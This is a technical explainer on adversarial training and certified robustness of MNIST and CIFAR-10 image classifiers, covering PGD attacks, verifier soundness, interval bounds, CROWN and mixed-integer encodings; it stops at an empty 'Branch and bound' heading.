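# Certified robustness of adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, and how certificates can mislead

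## What does it mean to train a classifier for robustness and to certify it?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that uses a picture's pixel values to score each of a fixed set of classes, then labels the picture with the highest-scoring class. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. Researchers knew by 2004 that spam filters had this weakness. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the groups of Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio independently found an effective way to generate adversarial examples in 2013, and Szegedy's group showed that it worked on deep image classifiers.

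The two main responses to small hostile changes are training for robustness and certification. Training for robustness changes how the classifier learns, so that these changes fool it less often. Certification is an attempt to prove, for a particular picture, that no change below a stated size can alter the label. Most of this work uses two small datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST holds handwritten digits in 28 by 28 grey pixels, and CIFAR-10 holds 32 by 32 colour pictures in ten classes.

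### Adversarial examples and the perturbation ball

The best-known adversarial example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph of a panda and shifted its pixel values up or down by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store. People cannot see the difference, but the network GoogLeNet changed its label to "gibbon" (*Adversarial Examples*, a 2017 survey).

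Goodfellow and his co-authors explained the effect with a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels. If an attacker moves each pixel by ε in the direction that raises a wrong class's score, that score rises by ε·m·n, where n is the number of pixels and m is the average size of the weights. The rise grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel moves by more than ε. In an invented example, 784 pixels with weights of size 0.05 and ε = 0.1 give a shift of 3.92. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically shift the score by about 0.14.

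This is why training on noisy images helps so little. An MNIST network trained by Goodfellow and colleagues misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples made with ε = 0.25. Adding random noise of that size to the training images reduced the error rate only to 86.2%, while training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%.

Defining "slightly" requires a way to measure distance, called a norm. In the ℓ∞ norm, the distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel value. In the ℓ2 norm, it is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation ball of radius ε around an image x, written B(x, ε), is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x. An ℓ∞ ball is a box, since each pixel can change by up to ε regardless of the others. In an ℓ2 ball, the squared changes can add up to at most ε², so an attacker can change a few pixels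 a lot or all of them a little.

The usual ℓ∞ radius on MNIST is ε = 0.3, which lets an attacker change every pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. The digit stays legible because nearly all MNIST pixels are black or white, and a black pixel can rise only to 0.3 while a white one can fall only to 0.7. With a radius above 0.5, robust classification is impossible because an attacker could turn every image into the same flat grey.

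The usual radius on CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Image files store each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change every value by up to 8, about 3% of the range.

A radius defines a region only when the norm is specified. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, the corners of an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3 lie at an ℓ2 distance of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4 from its centre, so the ball is a far larger set than an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.3.

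### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that is high when the network gives the correct class y of image x a low score. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss at each image with the worst loss anywhere in its ball:

min over θ of E₍x,y₎ [ max over x′ in B(x, ε) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

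Here E₍x,y₎ is the average over images and their correct labels. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the most damaging input in the ball. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem of finding weights for which even that input does little damage.

For networks of useful size the inner maximum is generally out of reach, so adversarial training relies on an approximation, normally an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point in the ball and repeats one step many times:

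1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For each pixel this shows whether the loss rises when the pixel gets brighter or darker. In the ℓ∞ version, keep only the sign.
2. Move every pixel by a fixed amount α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project back into the ball: if a pixel now differs from its original value by more than ε, put it back at the edge of the allowed interval. Pixels also have to stay between 0 and 1.

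As a formula, with Π for the projection:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign ∇ₓL(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y) )

With ε = 0.3, an MNIST pixel whose original value is 0.20 may lie anywhere from 0 to 0.50. If it has reached 0.495 and the gradient is positive, a step of 0.01 takes it to 0.505, and the projection returns it to 0.50.

Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST and 7 steps of two pixel levels each on CIFAR-10. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of length ε. That one step was enough to cut the accuracy of their ordinarily trained MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4%.

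*Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), describes a training loop that draws a batch of images, attacks each one using the current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. The loop repeats the attack at every update because examples that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones. Danskin's theorem is used to justify updating at the attacked image, since it shows that the gradient at the true maximiser gives the correct direction for the outer problem. However, the theorem's conditions do not hold for these networks, and PGD finds only approximate maximisers, so the evidence that the loop works is experimental.

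The choice of training attack matters a lot. At large ε, networks that Mądry's group trained against the one-step attack learned to handle the narrow set of examples it produces but had no resistance to PGD. The evidence for PGD was better. The group restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, but conceded that isolated points with a far higher loss could exist.

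That concession is the reason for certificates. Whatever point PGD finds lies in the ball, so the loss there can be at most the true maximum, and adversarial training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst case. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, sets this beside certified training, which minimises a computed upper bound:

loss at the attacked image ≤ worst loss in the ball ≤ computed bound

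The worst-case loss may still be large when the number on the left is small, but not when the number on the right is small. However, the bound on the right is usually larger than the true worst-case loss, and networks trained on the bound alone are less accurate on unaltered images. Many recent methods combine the two losses. Here, "robust-trained classifier" means one produced by adversarial training, certified training or a mixture of the two.

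### What a certificate states

Write F_k(x) for the score of class k on image x, and let c be the class that the classifier predicts for x. The margin is the score of c minus the highest score of any other class. A certificate for x at radius ε is the statement

for every x′ in B(x, ε): F_c(x′) − max over k ≠ c of F_k(x′) > 0

This means that the predicted class has the highest score at every point in the ball, so the label is the same throughout. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, write the condition in this form and also require pixel values to stay between 0 and 1.

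Checking every point in the ball is impractical. Even if the attacker may use only whole colour levels, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with up to 17 settings each, so the number of possible images can have nearly 3,800 digits. A verifier, the program that tries to prove the statement, computes limits that hold for the whole ball at once. *TorchLean* (2026), which formalises neural networks in the proof language Lean, includes the standard argument as a theorem. If class "3" scores at least 2.1 everywhere in the ball and no other class exceeds 1.8, the margin is at least 0.3 and the label is always "3". If the upper limit for some other class were 2.4, the limits would not show whether the label can change, because the low score for "3" and the high score for its rival might occur at different points, or the limits might be loose.

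A certificate does not refer to the correct label, so it can establish that a wrong prediction is stable, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking*. They also distinguish being robust from being certifiable. A network can be very hard to fool even though every attempt to prove it robust fails. For a linear classifier, by contrast, a formula gives the exact distance from any image to the nearest change of predicted label, but that distance may be tiny.

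*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if the classifier is robust whenever the verifier answers "robust", and as complete if the verifier answers "robust" whenever the classifier is robust. Neither property alone is enough to make a verifier useful, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "robust" is complete. The paper points out that an attack can also serve as a complete verifier if it answers "robust" whenever its search for an adversarial example fails. The search always fails when no adversarial example exists, so the verifier misses no robust case. It is not sound, because a weak search can miss an adversarial example that does exist.

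Definitions of a complete verifier vary slightly. Brau and colleagues require it to return a counterexample whenever the classifier is not robust, while Jia and Rinard expect either a proof or a counterexample. In practice, a complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has enough time. Deciding robustness exactly is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs (units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through), and the known methods can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Many verifiers are therefore incomplete and compute bounds instead.

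### Three accuracies and their order

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly at every point of their ball. It is usually infeasible to compute, but two other numbers bound it. Accuracy under attack, the upper bound, is the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly after a particular attack. Certified accuracy, the lower bound, is the share that the classifier labels correctly and for which a verifier has issued a certificate.

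This example uses an invented test set of 100 images, a PGD attack and a sound verifier. A tick means that the group of images counts towards the accuracy named at the top of the column.

| Group of images | Number | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Robust accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before any change | 3 | | | | |
| PGD finds an adversarial example | 12 | ✓ | | | |
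| An adversarial example exists, PGD misses it | 6 | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Robust, but the verifier finds no proof | 9 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Robust and certified | 70 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| **Total counted** | **100** | **97** | **85** | **79** | **70** |

The experimenter knows that 97 images are classified correctly, 85 survive the attack and 70 are certified, but not that 79 are actually robust. The attack failed on 15 images that the verifier couldn't certify, and the experimenter can't tell which 6 of them are vulnerable and which 9 are robust. A stronger attack would lower the 85 and a better verifier would raise the 70, without any change to the classifier.

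Certified accuracy can vary greatly with the verifier, so a low figure may reflect the verifier rather than the network. In *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026) ran three verifiers on one MNIST network at ε = 0.1 and got certified accuracies of 12.31%, 52.31% and 86.15%, compared with 90.00% accuracy under PGD.

The upper limit holds as long as the attack stays inside the ball and runs on the same classifier. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues, 2026) derives the lower limit from the stronger premise that the verifier is sound, meaning that its computed bound is never more optimistic than the true worst case. Real programs can break that premise and issue false certificates. Jia and Rinard built images that a verifier certified even though the running network changed its label inside the ball.

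A verifier can issue false certificates without changing the order of the three numbers. Suppose the verifier in the table wrongly certifies 4 of the 6 images whose adversarial examples PGD missed. Certified accuracy rises to 74%, still below the true robust accuracy of 79%. It exceeds robust accuracy only when false certificates outnumber the robust images the verifier fails to certify. If a complete verifier proves all 79 robust cases, one false certificate is enough. A results table with its columns in the right order is therefore weak evidence that the verifier is sound. If an attack succeeds on a certified image, that image's certificate is false and the verifier is unsound.

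### Three questions about a certificate

A certificate may be false for the network in use. The proof may concern an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers, while the network in use rounds at every operation. Szász and colleagues show that a verifier that is sound for the idealised network can be unsound for the one in use. The verifier may also contain programming errors.

Some certificates rely on sampling, so they hold only at a chosen level of confidence, and higher confidence requires more computation. In randomized smoothing, a program adds random noise to the input many times and takes the majority vote of the classifier's predictions. The resulting guarantee covers this voting classifier rather than the original network.

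A certificate can be true and certain yet cover only one image, one norm and one radius, so readers may take it to mean more than it does. It doesn't show whether the classifier's label is correct, whether a larger or different kind of change would alter that label, or how the classifier treats other images.

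## Why are MNIST and CIFAR-10 the standard test of certified robustness?

MNIST and CIFAR-10 are the standard test mainly because certification takes a lot of computation and these datasets are small. An MNIST image has 784 input values and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, and each dataset has 10,000 test images. A certificate covers one image, so measuring certified accuracy on a full test set takes up to 10,000 separate proofs, and each proof has to rule out the nine other classes.

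Verifying a whole test set is manageable when each proof takes a few seconds. The complete verifier that Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) describe in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* needed 3.52 seconds per image for one small MNIST network, or about ten hours for the whole test set on eight processors. The slowest verifier that Maleki and colleagues ran on an MNIST network took 329 minutes per image, which would add up to more than six years for the full test set. When they compared verifiers on larger networks, they used only 300 MNIST images and 200 CIFAR-10 images.

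ReLUs can make proofs slow. Each ReLU is either active (passing its input on) or inactive (outputting zero). If every ReLU kept the same state throughout the ball, the network would be linear there and its worst case would be easy to compute. When a ReLU can be in either state, an exact verifier may have to consider both, so 121 such ReLUs give up to 2¹²¹ combinations. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification is NP-complete. Good verifiers avoid most of the combinations in practice, but they still do far better on small networks.

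### Why the networks are trained for robustness

A verifier can prove little about an ordinarily trained classifier at the usual radii. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) attacked five undefended MNIST networks with a single gradient step, and the networks misclassified between 65% and 92% of the altered images.

In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network to reproduce the outputs of an adversarially trained one, using only unaltered images. It classified 81.32% of unaltered test images correctly but only 0.52% under attack at 8/255, so even a perfect verifier could certify at most 52 correct predictions out of 10,000.

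This depends on the radius. A network trained in the same way kept 30.72% accuracy under attack at 2/255, and Maleki and colleagues certified 60% of the images they tested on an ordinarily trained MNIST network at ε = 0.1. Ordinary networks can therefore have some robustness worth proving at small radii, though very little at 0.3 on MNIST or 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

Training also affects how long a proof takes. A ReLU is stable on an image if it stays active, or stays inactive, throughout the ball. The verifier can then replace it with a linear function and need not consider two cases. Tjeng and colleagues counted the ReLUs that their verifier could not show to be stable on MNIST at ε = 0.1:

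| Network | Training | ReLUs | Possibly unstable, per image | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | Certified | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional | Adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 135.7 s |
| Large convolutional | Certified | 48,064 | 312 | 46.3 s |
| One hidden layer | Certified, by another method | 500 | 298 | 312.4 s |

Proofs took almost 40 times as long for the small convolutional network with adversarial training as for the one with certified training, although both have the same architecture. Size alone predicts proof time poorly, since the slowest network had only 500 ReLUs. The verifier also saves time when rough bounds are enough to rule out a rival class. It could rule out an average of 6.6 classes per image this way for the small network with certified training, 3.1 for the adversarially trained one and none for the 500-ReLU network.

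Adversarially trained networks remain hard to certify, even with newer software. Melis and colleagues gave α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, 1,000 seconds per image on five such networks. It did not prove robustness for any of the first ten images on any of the networks. Most networks in recent tables of certified accuracy therefore come from certified training or a mixture of certified and adversarial training. Their makers trained them to be easy to certify, so they are not a random sample of robust classifiers.

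### Training for stable ReLUs

Rewarding ReLU stability during training can make proofs faster. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, started from an adversarially trained MNIST network. Given an hour per image, a verifier could prove this network robust at ε = 0.1 on only 19 of the first 100 test images.

They first made the weights sparse, setting many of them to zero so that the verifier had fewer variables. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights produced most of this sparsity, and they then set the remaining tiny weights to zero. The verifier could now prove robustness for 89% of the full test set with a limit of 120 seconds per image, and its average time fell from 2,970 seconds to 12.

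Their next step targeted the ReLUs directly. Let l and u be lower and upper bounds on a ReLU's input over the ball. If both bounds have the same sign, the ReLU is stable and the product l·u is positive. For each ReLU, Xiao and colleagues added this term to the training loss, multiplied by a weight that they chose:

−tanh(1 + l·u)

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The penalty term is close to +1 for bounds of −2 and 2, and about −0.96 for bounds of 0.5 and 2. Lowering the loss therefore tends to move both bounds to the same side of zero. A plain count of unstable ReLUs would not work as a penalty because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the count unchanged, so training would have no gradient to follow. The bounds come from a fast calculation that can overestimate the range of a ReLU's input but never underestimate it, so the penalty applies to every unstable ReLU.

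Among MNIST networks that differed only in this penalty, a strong setting cut the number of unstable ReLUs by 84% and made verification 65 times faster, but lowered clean accuracy by one percentage point. Milder settings made verification 4 to 13 times faster on MNIST and lowered clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On CIFAR-10, verification was only 1.6 to 3.7 times faster.

A network that is easier to certify is not necessarily more robust. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the penalty raised certified accuracy, the share of images the verifier could prove robust within the time limit, from 7.09% to 20.27%. But clean accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45%, and accuracy under a PGD attack fell from 31.28% to 26.78%.

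A network can also be made harder to verify without changing its robustness. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called ReluSplitter that rewrites a network so that stable ReLUs become unstable. The rewritten network computes the same function, so it is exactly as robust as before.

### How the radii became customary

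The testbed emerged within about two years. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues published adversarial training with PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10. At about the same time, two groups developed certified training. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter used a linear program to bound the worst-case loss, while Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues used a semidefinite program, which optimises over matrices and takes more computation.

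These bounds were hard to compare because each worked best on networks trained with it. According to Xiao and colleagues, Raghunathan's group found its bound much less effective on a network trained with Wong and Kolter's method, and Wong and Kolter's bound was likewise much less effective on a network trained with Raghunathan's. A complete verifier offered a more neutral test, and Tjeng and colleagues ran one on networks from several groups, including Wong's and Raghunathan's. On some of the MNIST networks, for every test image, the verifier either proved the network robust or found an adversarial example. This gave the first exact figures for the robust accuracy of MNIST classifiers.

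Their experiments used radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on MNIST, and 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues kept all of these except 0.4 and copied Wong's network architecture to make comparison easier. But two of the earlier results they quoted for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 actually used a radius of 0.03, or 7.65/255, which makes the task slightly easier.

By 2026 the usual perturbation radii were 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST and 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Melis and colleagues used these four radii and a seven-layer convolutional network to match recent work. Reusing these settings makes results comparable, but it does not show that an attacker would be limited to these radii, or that every change within them is harmless to a human viewer. Tjeng and colleagues left open how to define the set of changes that keep an image looking the same.

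### The thresholding shortcut on MNIST

MNIST is unusually easy to defend in the ℓ∞ norm. Tramèr and colleagues found that more than 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. A simple defence is therefore to round every pixel to black or white before classifying the image.

If the cut-off is 0.5 and the attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.3, a pixel that starts at 0.1 can rise only to 0.4, which still rounds to 0. Only pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8 can cross the cut-off. About 47 of the 784 pixels are in that range, and rounding removes any change the attacker makes to the others.

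Tramèr and colleagues added this step to an ordinary convolutional network that had no adversarial training. Its error rate under a repeated gradient attack was at most 11.4%, which they judged similar to the robustness of Mądry's adversarially trained network. This result doesn't prove robustness, especially since rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which can hinder gradient-based attacks. But the limit on how many pixels can flip holds for every attack inside the ball.

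Rotating the digits by 20 degrees and then attacking them reduced the accuracy of both networks to 65%, although rotation alone caused less than 5% error.

A high score on MNIST may therefore be due as much to the black-and-white images as to the training method. Tramèr and colleagues suggested this as a reason why MNIST results do not always generalise to harder tasks, and they knew of no similarly simple step for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. No such step is known for CIFAR-10 either. Its pictures contain many intermediate colour values, and rounding them to 0 or 1 would discard most of the shading. CIFAR-10 is the harder test, even though the larger of its usual radii, 8/255 (about 0.03), is only about a tenth of the larger MNIST radius.

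### What researchers test in 2026

Researchers still use both datasets regularly. In June 2026 Melis and colleagues tested a new form of certified training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and 64-by-64-pixel images. In October Maleki and colleagues tested a new verifier on only MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their main comparison used networks with about 166,000 and 417,000 parameters.

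The annual verification competition covers a wider range of tasks. Of the 24 benchmarks in its regular track in 2026, five use MNIST or CIFAR-10 at least in part. Others concern aircraft collision avoidance, power grids, malware and database software. The largest image classifier, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters and takes 150,528 input values, but its benchmark contains only 18 problems, and some of them let the attacker change just one pixel. The competition's vision transformers, a newer type of image network, run on CIFAR-10 and have fewer than 80,000 parameters because the benchmark's proposers shrank them to make verification feasible.

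MNIST now barely distinguishes between training methods. Melis and colleagues compared six methods at ε = 0.1 and found certified accuracies within 0.4 percentage points of each other, a difference of about 40 test images. They describe performance on the dataset as saturated. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the best and worst of seven methods differ by nine points.

CIFAR-10 is also still hard for verifiers. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, given 1,000 seconds per image, could neither prove nor disprove robustness at 2/255 for 658 of 10,000 test images on one CIFAR-10 network, and for 1,433 on a wider version of the same network.

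### Do the results carry over to larger models?

Researchers have good reason to use a common test when they compare methods. If two groups use different images, radii and networks, nobody can tell whether the better score comes from the better method. Small networks can also be verified exactly, and researchers can use the exact results to check methods that need less computation. Tjeng and colleagues, for instance, found adversarial examples that PGD had missed, and measured how far the bounds from incomplete verifiers fell short of the true distance to the nearest adversarial example.

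The objection is that a method may succeed on small images for reasons that don't apply elsewhere. The thresholding shortcut is one such reason, and the results of Melis and colleagues suggest that the problem is not confined to MNIST. SortNet, a specialised architecture that does not use ReLUs, had the highest certified accuracy of seven methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but came second to last at 2/255 and last on TinyImageNet. A ranking that can change this much between two radii on one dataset is weak evidence about which method would do best on a model hundreds of times larger.

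Larger networks are also harder to verify. Xiao and colleagues trained a small and a larger MNIST network at ε = 0.3. The larger one had slightly higher accuracy against PGD, 93.25% compared with 92.05%, but the share of images that the verifier could prove robust within the time limit fell from 80.68% to 59.60%. They tested only 1,000 images on the larger network and used looser bounds to train it, so size may not account for the whole drop.

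Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 applies only to the network tested and to that dataset, so extending the result to photographs of ordinary size requires separate evidence. Failures generalize more readily, because one false certificate for a small MNIST network shows that a verifier is unsound, however it performs on larger models.

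## How is a robustness certificate computed?

A verifier certifies an image by finding a positive lower bound on the margin over the entire perturbation ball. Methods differ in how close this bound comes to the margin's true minimum and in how long they take. These differences are easiest to see on a network small enough to check by hand.

This one takes an image of two pixels, x1 and x2, and has two ReLUs:

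z1 = x1 + x2
z2 = x1 − x2
margin = ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) − 0.5

For the image (0.6, 0.4), z1 is 1.0, z2 is 0.2 and the margin is 0.3. If the attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.14, x1 can lie anywhere from 0.46 to 0.74 and x2 from 0.26 to 0.54. The verifier has to show that the margin stays positive throughout this square.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation replaces every number in the network with an interval and passes the intervals forward, layer by layer. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give the rule for a linear layer with weights W and biases b. If the layer's inputs have midpoints μ and half-widths r, its outputs have

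midpoints μ′ = Wμ + b
half-widths r′ = |W| r

where |W| is the matrix of weights with their signs removed. In the example both half-widths are 0.14 + 0.14 = 0.28, so z1 lies between 0.72 and 1.28, and z2 between −0.08 and 0.48. A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so it is enough to apply it to the two ends of each interval. ReLU(z1) then lies between 0.72 and 1.28, and ReLU(z2) between 0 and 0.48. The lower bound combines the lowest value of the first with the highest value of the second:

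0.72 − 0.48 − 0.5 = −0.26

The bound is negative, so the method fails to certify the image. But these two extremes cannot occur together, because ReLU(z1) is 0.72 only when x1 is 0.46, and ReLU(z2) is 0.48 only when x1 is 0.74. The intervals give the range of each quantity but don't capture that both depend on the same pixels.

The method is attractive because it takes only about as much computation as running the network twice. Gowal and colleagues also found that training networks to minimise the interval bound removed much of its looseness. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the share of test images without a proof of robustness fell from 19.32%, the best earlier result, to 8.05%. They measured the 8.05% with a complete verifier, so it does not depend on interval bounds alone.

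### The Lipschitz test

A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the margin can change: moving the input by a distance δ changes the margin by at most L·δ. An image is therefore robust at radius ε if

margin at the image > L·ε

In the example, changing each pixel by at most δ changes z1 and z2 by at most 2δ each. A ReLU never enlarges a change, and the last layer can add the two together, so the output changes by at most 4δ and L = 4. At ε = 0.14 the test fails because 0.3 is less than Lε = 0.56. It succeeds only for radii below 0.3/4 = 0.075.

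This calculation takes the worst case of each layer separately. It ignores which ReLUs are active at a given input and the possibility that changes in one layer cancel in the next. When both ReLUs are active, x1 drops out and the margin is 2·x2 − 0.5, which changes by at most 2δ. The smallest valid constant for the whole network is also 2, and with L = 2 the test would succeed for every radius below 0.15. Finding the smallest constant for a large network takes a lot of computation, so verifiers usually use a larger one computed from the layers.

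*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes the usual version of the test for ℓ2 balls, which uses a separate Lipschitz constant L for each pair of classes. The constants come from the spectral norm of each weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Programs approximate this norm by repeated multiplication, some from below and others from above. Only an approximation from above is safe, because too small an L could certify an image that is not robust. Once the constants are known, each image needs one run of the network and a few comparisons, which take milliseconds. Researchers have applied the test to models with billions of parameters.

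### Linear relaxation and CROWN

Interval bounds fail in the example because they lose track of the pixels. A verifier can keep track of them by carrying formulas through the network in place of intervals. Linear layers cause no difficulty, but a ReLU has a bend at zero. If its input z can be anywhere from l (below zero) to u (above zero), the ReLU is unstable, and the verifier replaces it with straight lines that lie above and below it. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph:

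ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

For z2, the interval calculation gave l = −0.08 and u = 0.48, so the slope is 0.48/0.56 = 6/7 and the line is (6/7)(z2 + 0.08). ReLU(z2) has a minus sign in the margin, so overestimating it can only underestimate the margin. The other ReLU is stable, because z1 is always positive, and ReLU(z1) is simply z1. Substituting both gives

margin ≥ (x1 + x2) − (6/7)(x1 − x2 + 0.08) − 0.5
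   = (1/7)·x1 + (13/7)·x2 − 0.5686

Both pixels have positive coefficients, so this expression is smallest when both are at their lowest values, 0.46 and 0.26. The result is

0.0657 + 0.4829 − 0.5686 = −0.02

This bound is much closer than −0.26 but still too low for a certificate. At that corner of the square, z2 and ReLU(z2) are both 0.2, but the line gives 0.24, so the bound is 0.04 below the actual margin of 0.02. The formula still contains both pixels, but the method has discarded the bend in the ReLU by replacing it with a line.

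Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, turned this idea into a general procedure called CROWN. It starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces each unstable ReLU with the upper line if the ReLU's coefficient is negative and a lower line if it is positive. It then substitutes the preceding linear layer, and continues until the formula contains only pixels. For an ℓ∞ ball, the minimum of this formula is its value at the original image minus ε times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which in the example is again 0.26 − 0.14 × 2 = −0.02. CROWN finds l and u for each ReLU in the same way, by treating that ReLU's input as the output of a shorter network. For a network with over 10,000 neurons, the whole calculation took about a minute on one processor core.

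The lower line can have any slope α between 0 and 1, because ReLU(z) ≥ αz for every z. Every such slope gives a valid bound, but some give a much higher bound than others. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, adjusted the slopes by gradient steps to raise the bound, a method now known as α-CROWN. The slopes make no difference in the two-pixel example, because its only unstable ReLU has a negative coefficient and so needs the upper line.

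### The relaxation gap

No other choice of lines fixes the problem in the example. The upper line, together with the conditions ReLU(z) ≥ 0 and ReLU(z) ≥ z, encloses the ReLU's graph in a triangle, and no smaller convex region contains the whole graph. Any method that relaxes each ReLU separately in this way therefore cannot produce tighter bounds than the triangle does.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) measured how much the limit matters by computing the best bound that the triangles allow on a range of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, which took more than 22 CPU-years. This bound was only slightly better than the one from Wong and Kolter's faster method. The distance at which PGD found an adversarial example was still 1.5 to 5 times the largest radius that the best bound could certify.

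Part of that gap could come from PGD, which may miss closer adversarial examples, but exact measurements suggest that the relaxation causes much of the gap. Tjeng and colleagues computed the true ℓ∞ distance to the nearest adversarial example for small MNIST networks, and the best radius from an incomplete verifier was less than half that distance. If a network were robust up to a radius of 0.1, those verifiers would have certified it only up to about 0.05.

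One source of the gap is visible in the example. The triangle treats z2 as a number that may lie anywhere between −0.08 and 0.48, and ignores that it equals x1 − x2. Tjeng and colleagues note that a verifier can add further constraints when a ReLU's input is a weighted sum of quantities with known bounds. At the four corners of the square of allowed images, ReLU(z2) equals 0.2, 0.48, 0 and 0.2, and the plane

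0.2 + (x1 − 0.46) − (5/7)(x2 − 0.26)

is at least as high at each of them. ReLU(z2) is a convex function of the pixels, so the plane lies on or above it throughout the square. Using this plane in place of the upper line raises the lower bound from −0.02 to 0.02, which is enough for a certificate. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presents two verifiers that use tighter inequalities for single ReLUs. On a set of benchmark networks, the faster one outperformed the best possible method based on triangles.

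Other relaxations link several neurons at once. Maleki and colleagues add constraints on the products of selected pairs of variables, which gives a second-order cone program. A semidefinite program constrains all such products together. If all the methods start from the same bounds on each variable, the semidefinite program is at least as tight as the cone program, which is at least as tight as the linear program with triangles. Tighter programs tend to take longer to solve, so Maleki and colleagues try the faster verifiers first for each rival class and run a slower one only if those fail. On a small MNIST network, this cut the average time by up to 86% and certified as many images as the semidefinite verifier alone.

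### Encoding a ReLU with a 0/1 variable

An exact verifier has to represent the bend itself. MIPVerify, the complete verifier that Tjeng and colleagues built, gives each unstable ReLU a variable a that can be only 0 or 1. With z for the ReLU's input and y for its output, the constraints are

y ≥ 0
y ≥ z
y ≤ u·a
y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a = 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0, and the second then requires z to be at most 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y to equal z, and the first then requires z to be at least 0. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly. MIPVerify gives a mixed-integer solver these constraints, the equations for the linear layers and the limits on the pixels, and the solver looks for the smallest possible margin.

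A solver of this kind usually begins by letting a take any value between 0 and 1. The last two constraints then combine into CROWN's upper line, which gives the triangle again. In the example, the smallest margin is then −0.02, at the image (0.46, 0.26) with a = 0.5 and y = 0.24. A real ReLU can't be half on, so the solver next tries a = 1 and a = 0 separately. The smallest margin is 0.02 with a = 1 and 0.42 with a = 0. The exact minimum over the ball is therefore 0.02, so the image is robust.

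Using separate bounds l and u makes verification much faster. Several earlier verifiers instead used −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u. In the example, M is 0.48, which lowers the relaxed bound from −0.02 to −0.12. When Tjeng and colleagues used M in their own verifier, MIPVerify, its mean time per image on one MNIST network rose from 3.5 seconds to 4,598 seconds, most of it spent computing the bounds. MIPVerify also saves time by computing interval bounds first and solving linear programs only for the ReLUs that the intervals leave undecided. Without this shortcut, the mean time roughly doubled.

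### Branch and bound

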